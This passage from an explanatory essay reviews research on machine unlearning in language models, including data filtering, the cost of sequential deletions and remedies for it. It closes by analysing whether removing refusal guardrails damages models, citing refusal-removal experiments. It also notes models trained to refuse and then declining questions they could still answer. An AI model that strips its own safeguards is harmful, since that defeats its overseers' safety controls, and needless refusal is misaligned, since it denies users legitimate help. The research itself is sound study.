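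The methods are also imprecise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that RMU and similar methods disturb the model's internal state without regard to which features it contains, although different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping parts of it. More selective methods could reduce the damage, but they can't separate a fact's dangerous uses from its harmless ones.

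The damage seems to stay contained when subjects are further apart. Li and colleagues also tried removing physics, partly because it is relatively separate from the rest of MMLU. Physics scores fell considerably, but mathematics scores changed little. Physics relies heavily on mathematics but is seldom needed for it, so the result suggests that removing a subject needn't harm the skills it draws on, though one experiment can't establish a general rule.

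Li and colleagues did not use their own unlearning method on hazardous chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. They also warned that deleting cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggested that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users.

### Does the knowledge go away?

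Further training can often recover an unlearned ability, as Li and colleagues found with RMU and cybersecurity, which suggests that unlearning methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one, might make the removal last. The new model would learn only from the old one's outputs and wouldn't inherit the weights that still held the suppressed knowledge. But training a new model is expensive, and avoiding that expense was the main reason to use unlearning.

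### Leaving the material out

A developer can also keep the material out of the training data, so there is nothing to delete. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats.

The filter first checked each document against a simple word list. About 92% of the documents passed, and the strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents. For example, the word list might flag a page that advises covering your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, but the page might pass the second check. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. Every model trained on the same total amount of text, so the filtered models trained on some documents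 more than once.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and they did no better than chance when they had to complete a statement instead of choosing among lettered options. O'Brien and colleagues found "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" on the non-biology parts of MMLU and three tests of common sense and language. The models' ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on that biology, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted.

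This is better evidence about the effects of missing knowledge than most unlearning studies provide. Unlearning removes knowledge by altering a finished model, so it is hard to tell whether the missing knowledge or the alteration caused the damage. Filtering doesn't alter a finished model, and the damage to unrelated abilities didn't appear. That suggests much of the wider harm from unlearning comes from altering the model rather than from the missing knowledge.

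This conclusion has limits. It concerns abilities outside biology, and ordinary biology is where a loss is most likely, because the researchers deliberately filtered too much. Their models were also weak by current standards. The baseline got only about half of the hazardous biology questions right, and a stronger model might learn more from the documents that were removed. The filtered models lacked dangerous facts but could still read and apply them when they appeared in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

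### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its training grew, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Before releasing the weights, it removed that material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

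Moonshot's own test requires the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore took away only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Kimi K3.

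There is no sign that general performance suffered, but Moonshot compared the versions with and without the security material only on hacking. For other tests, it published scores only for the released version. That version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, and beat Kimi K3 on Moonshot's internal coding test by 61.2 to 55.95. These scores rule out a collapse in performance, but the version that kept the security material might have scored a little higher.

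O'Brien and colleagues could bring their models close to chance because their questions depended on particular facts, which a model can't work out if it has never read them. The effect on hacking was small, probably because writing an attack on a program depends largely on understanding code, and Moonshot had kept the data that teaches this. To remove most of the remaining 81%, Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming.

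## Why repeated unlearning does growing damage

Deleting one subject from a model may lower its general performance by only a point or two, but requests for deletion keep arriving as users close their accounts, publishers object to the use of their books, and regulators report harmful material. Sequential unlearning means carrying out these requests one after another on the same model. Several studies have found that the damage grows with the number of requests. This finding is the basis for the premise, in the argument about guardrails, that deletion does compounding harm, although "compounding" can mean two different things.

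### Two kinds of compounding

Suppose each request costs a model a fixed share $d$ of the performance it has left. After $k$ requests, its performance is

$$U_k = U_0\,(1-d)^k$$

where $U_0$ is its original performance. If each request costs 3%, 20 requests leave 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. No request does proportionally more harm than the one before, and in points each costs slightly less, because there is less left to lose.

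Alternatively, earlier requests could make later ones more harmful. In a simple version, the share lost grows by a factor $g$ each time:

$$U_k = U_0 \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - d\,g^{\,i-1}\right)$$

If the first request reduces performance by 3% and each later request causes a percentage drop 1.1 times as large as the last ($g = 1.1$), the twentieth request reduces the remaining performance by 18%, leaving 16% of the original.

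*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the steady build-up of losses "accumulative decline" and the escalation "cascading degradation". The two are hard to tell apart in a short test, since the examples above leave 86% and 83% after five requests.

### Losses over a series of requests

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles and then made it forget four portions of them in succession, each about 0.8 million tokens long. They used gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain term, and measured utility by asking the model about articles it was supposed to keep. Utility tended to fall significantly as the model was made to forget more portions.

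Much of the damage came from removing the first portion. Without a retain term, both methods cut the utility score from 55 to zero in that single removal. With a retain term, they cut it to between 27 and 45. Lee and colleagues also found that utility fell as they removed more text at once, up to all 3.3 million tokens. So part of the decline over four requests may come from the total amount of text removed rather than the repetition.

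In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted four school subjects from Llama 2 7B, first biology, then physics, chemistry and economics. They tested the model on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two question sets largely unrelated to the deleted material. Some methods caused a sharp drop after the first deletion request. Two others, PO and SOPO, which train the model to give random or evasive answers on the deleted subject, did damage more slowly, but by the fourth request they had reduced accuracy by 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenBookQA. If those are shares of the original accuracy, they average about 5% and 9% per request, which could fit either kind of compounding.

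In another test by Gao and colleagues, SOPO did growing damage only close to the deleted material. They used it to delete sets of 2, 10 and 20 fictional authors in three successive requests. Accuracy on questions about other fictional authors, whom the model was supposed to remember, fell with every request, from 85.8% to 83.7%, 81.5% and 80.2%. Accuracy on questions about world facts was 86.3% at the start, 83.7% after the first request and 84.2% after the third. With gradient ascent, accuracy on world facts was 82.1% after the first request and zero after the second.

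Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *FIT to Forget* that earlier studies usually stopped before ten unlearning requests. They used gradient ascent to process 100 requests on Llama 3 8B, and the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep collapsed within the first 25. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the school mathematics test GSM8K after a longer test of 300 requests.

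| Method | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, never trained on the forgotten texts | 66.0 | 70.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on texts to keep | 62.2 | 68.1 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a retain term | 61.2 | 61.0 | 53.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing, while NPO lowered the MMLU score by less than 12% over 300 requests, an average of about 0.04% each. The requests were tiny, since Xu and colleagues drew them from a collection of only 600 short texts. The average drop per request is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the requests were.

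The damage didn't always grow. Xu and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model matched the reference model on the texts it was supposed to keep. With gradient ascent plus ordinary training, the score was 0.01 after 60 requests but 0.48 after 300. The model had partly recovered, probably because every deletion came with more training on those texts.

### How one deletion makes the next more harmful

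Suppose a blogging website has trained a model on its users' posts. Two users who wrote about programming in a similar style ask the company, a month apart, to delete their posts from the model. Deleting the first user's posts also lowers the probability the model assigns to the second user's posts, because the two sets of posts share vocabulary, structure and subject matter.

When the second deletion request arrives, the model has already partly forgotten the posts it covers. The developer still applies the usual amount of unlearning, which goes far beyond what is needed to stop the model from reproducing them. The extra changes to the weights damage other abilities without achieving any useful forgetting. They also weaken the model's memory of a third user's posts, so the next deletion overshoots by even more.

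Gradient ascent makes this worse. In Zhang and colleagues' simple classifier, the size of each update is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. If $p$ is 0.8 when unlearning begins, this factor starts at 0.2. If an earlier deletion has already lowered $p$ to 0.4, it starts at 0.6, which makes the first update three times as large.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved a version of this for the same kind of classifier and two related requests:

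$$\lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{second}} \rVert > \lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{alone}} \rVert + T\,C\sqrt{n}$$

Here $\Delta\theta_{\text{second}}$ is the change in the weights when the model carries out a request after a related one, and $\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}$ is the change when it carries out the same request without the earlier one. The size of each change is its effect on the classifier's scores for the examples. $T$ is the number of training steps, $n$ is the number of examples, and $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. The gap between the two sizes grows with each training step.

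NPO should resist the cascade, because its updates weaken once a text has become much less probable than it was under the original model. But if the developer uses the current model as the reference at the start of each unlearning request, the updates start at full strength again, however much the model has already forgotten.

### Successive and independent deletions

To test this explanation, Wuerkaixi and colleagues used NPO with a retain term to remove a model's knowledge of five groups of fictional authors. Just before each deletion request, they measured the probability the model assigned to the answers it was about to forget. Those probabilities had already fallen substantially.

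They then compared two procedures. In one, a single model carried out all five requests in succession. In the other, they started from the original model each time and deleted just one group. They tuned the training so that both procedures caused a similar degree of forgetting. The successive deletions reduced utility more than the independent ones, and the losses became increasingly severe. This wouldn't happen if each request removed a constant share of utility, because a deletion would then remove the same share whether or not others had come before it.

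The growth is also visible in the scores after each request. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar series of requests on another model. The table shows the share of the remaining utility lost with each request, calculated from the two studies' utility scores.

| Request | NPO with a retain term, Phi-1.5 | "I don't know" training with a retain term, Phi-1.5 | NPO, Llama 3.2 3B |
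|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 40% | 1% | 17% |

With NPO, later requests did much more damage than early ones in both studies. The damage to Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, grew even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the size of the training steps after each request to prevent a collapse. This pattern is common but not universal. Training Phi-1.5 to say "I don't know" about the deleted authors did the most damage at the third request and very little at the fifth.

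The utility score can exaggerate a collapse because it is a harmonic mean of several measures, and one very low value greatly reduces it. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.02 average 0.54, but their harmonic mean is 0.06.

If the damage grows because requests overlap, unrelated requests should do less harm. Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between unlearning news articles and Harry Potter books. Utility fell only slightly when a Potter book followed news, but with ordinary methods it dropped sharply at the next request, which was for news again. When they deleted three Potter books in a row from Llama 2 7B, NPO with a retain term cut the model's score for completing sentences on everyday subjects, a measure of general usefulness, from 0.76 to zero.

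### Remedies

Belieni and colleagues stop new deletions from disturbing old ones. After each request, they record the main directions of the signals that enter each layer when the model processes the forgotten text. Before making any later change to that layer's weights, they subtract the part that acts on those directions, much as Sun and colleagues did to protect general abilities during safety training. The corrected change doesn't affect the layer's response to a signal made up of those directions, so it neither restores the forgotten text nor suppresses it further. However, each request can use up as many as 256 directions per layer, so a layer that takes in 2,048 numbers could run out of directions after eight requests.

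Gao and colleagues leave the original model's nearly 7 billion weights unchanged and train a small add-on module, of about 20 million weights, to give evasive answers about the material to be unlearned. A separate detector estimates how closely each prompt resembles that material, and the closer the resemblance, the more the module affects the answer. Unrelated questions go to what is in effect the original model, with 5.6% more computing per answer. The design also needs no retain set, which matters because a developer may lose the right to use old training data. With ordinary methods, performance on related subjects dropped sharply when Gao and colleagues cut the retain set to about 250 examples. However, the knowledge stays in the model, so anyone who has the weights can get to it by leaving out the module.

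Other remedies limit what each request changes. Wuerkaixi and colleagues steer each request toward different weights and ask for less forgetting where the model has already partly forgotten. Xu and colleagues discard the parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, choose a gentler or harsher method for each request, and update only a quarter of the layers.

| Remedy | Measure | Original | Ordinary methods | With the remedy |
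|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, added to gradient ascent (Belieni and colleagues) | Utility after 5 requests, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.599 | 0.159 | 0.461 |
| Projection, added to NPO (Belieni and colleagues) | Utility after 5 requests, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.667 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| Gated module (Gao and colleagues) | World facts after 3 requests, Llama 2 7B | 86.3% | 0% (gradient ascent), 84.2% (SOPO) | 86.1% |
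| Different weights for each request (Wuerkaixi and colleagues) | Utility after 5 requests, Phi-1.5 | 0.524 | 0.184 (NPO with a retain term) | 0.453 |
| Filtering and choice of method (Xu and colleagues) | MMLU after 300 requests, Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 58.4% (NPO) | 65.6% |

When Xu and colleagues left out the filter for repeated material, the MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points and the GSM8K score by 1.3. When they instead used one fixed method for every request, the GSM8K score fell from 57% to 14%. Overlap between requests therefore accounts for only part of the damage, at least in their data.

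A developer can also collect requests and carry them out as one batch. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues deleted the same material all at once instead of in succession, utility declined only mildly as the amount of material grew. But Lee and colleagues note that European data protection law gives a developer 30 days to fulfill a request, so the developer can't hold a request to combine it with one that arrives on day 31.

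Most figures in the table come from the inventors of each remedy, and other researchers sometimes got far worse results. Belieni and colleagues tried Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method on Llama 3.2 1B, and utility fell from 0.599 to 0.004 after five requests. Yet Xu and colleagues found that the same method preserved an MMLU score of 62.2% through 300 requests. Belieni and colleagues also found that the gated module kept 96% of the smaller model's utility on fictional authors but barely made it forget them. When they deleted facts about real people from the larger model, the module made it forget, but utility fell from 0.497 to 0.062. Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so chance or tuning could explain some of these contradictions.

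Most tests of sequential unlearning use models of about 7 or 8 billion weights, and some use much smaller ones. Larger models may withstand more requests, but the evidence is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' tests of gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's similarity to the reference model had fallen to zero by the 60th request, whereas Qwen3-14B's was still 0.68 at that point and reached zero only by the 180th. With NPO, however, Qwen3-14B lost 27 points on GSM8K over 300 requests, while Llama 3 8B lost 8. Two models from different families can't establish a trend, and both are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

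### Does removing guardrails work the same way?

Removing refusals is normally a single operation, but the argument about guardrails depends on it being like a long series of deletions. With one request, both formulas for compounding give a single loss of $d$, which averaged about 2% with the gentler of Halloran's two approaches.

Unlearning and guardrail removal also have different targets. Unlearning targets knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, which is spread through the model and may be needed for other subjects. Guardrail removal targets refusal, a behavior that developers add late, sometimes with very few examples. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology will struggle with some medical questions, but it is hard to think of an ordinary task that a model can do only if it refuses other requests.

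Deleting knowledge of just 20 invented authors in five steps reduced Phi-1.5's utility by almost two thirds, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the damage in these experiments. The damage must have come mainly from the way the researchers changed the weights. This is evidence against the idea that abilities collapse because they depended on what the developer deleted. But it is also the best support for the analogy with guardrails, because a crude method can do damage whatever it is meant to remove.

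Removing refusals is a kind of unlearning in which the model should forget its refusals and keep everything else. Belieni and colleagues warn that their procedure could remove safety-relevant knowledge. If someone retrained a model to remove refusals one topic at a time, the first round would also weaken refusals on the other topics, because refusals on different topics resemble one another. Later rounds would then train against a behavior that was mostly gone, and those are the conditions for cascading degradation. Even without a cascade, the damage from careless retraining could add up. Halloran's harsher approach reduced ordinary performance by 13.4%, and five rounds at that rate would leave 49% of the original performance.

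This is a good reason to expect damage from repeated, clumsy alterations, but not from the absence of refusals. The similarity between refusals would make a cascade severe, but it also means a single round can weaken refusals on many topics at once, so a cascade is largely unnecessary. More training also doesn't always do more damage. Halloran took models that had already lost many of their refusals and gave them a long course of ordinary training, and their performance hardly changed.

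In the sequential experiment closest to guardrails, Belieni and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions rather than to stop refusing them. Each request trained Llama 3.2 1B to respond to questions about two fictional authors with refusals such as "I don't know". Its utility fell from 0.599 to 0.562 after the first request, 0.248 after the second and 0.037 after the fifth. The model had probably begun to refuse questions it could still answer, as Zhang and colleagues' models did with common-sense questions. Because utility is a harmonic mean, those refusals would pull it close to zero. If so, removing the refusals would restore much of the score.
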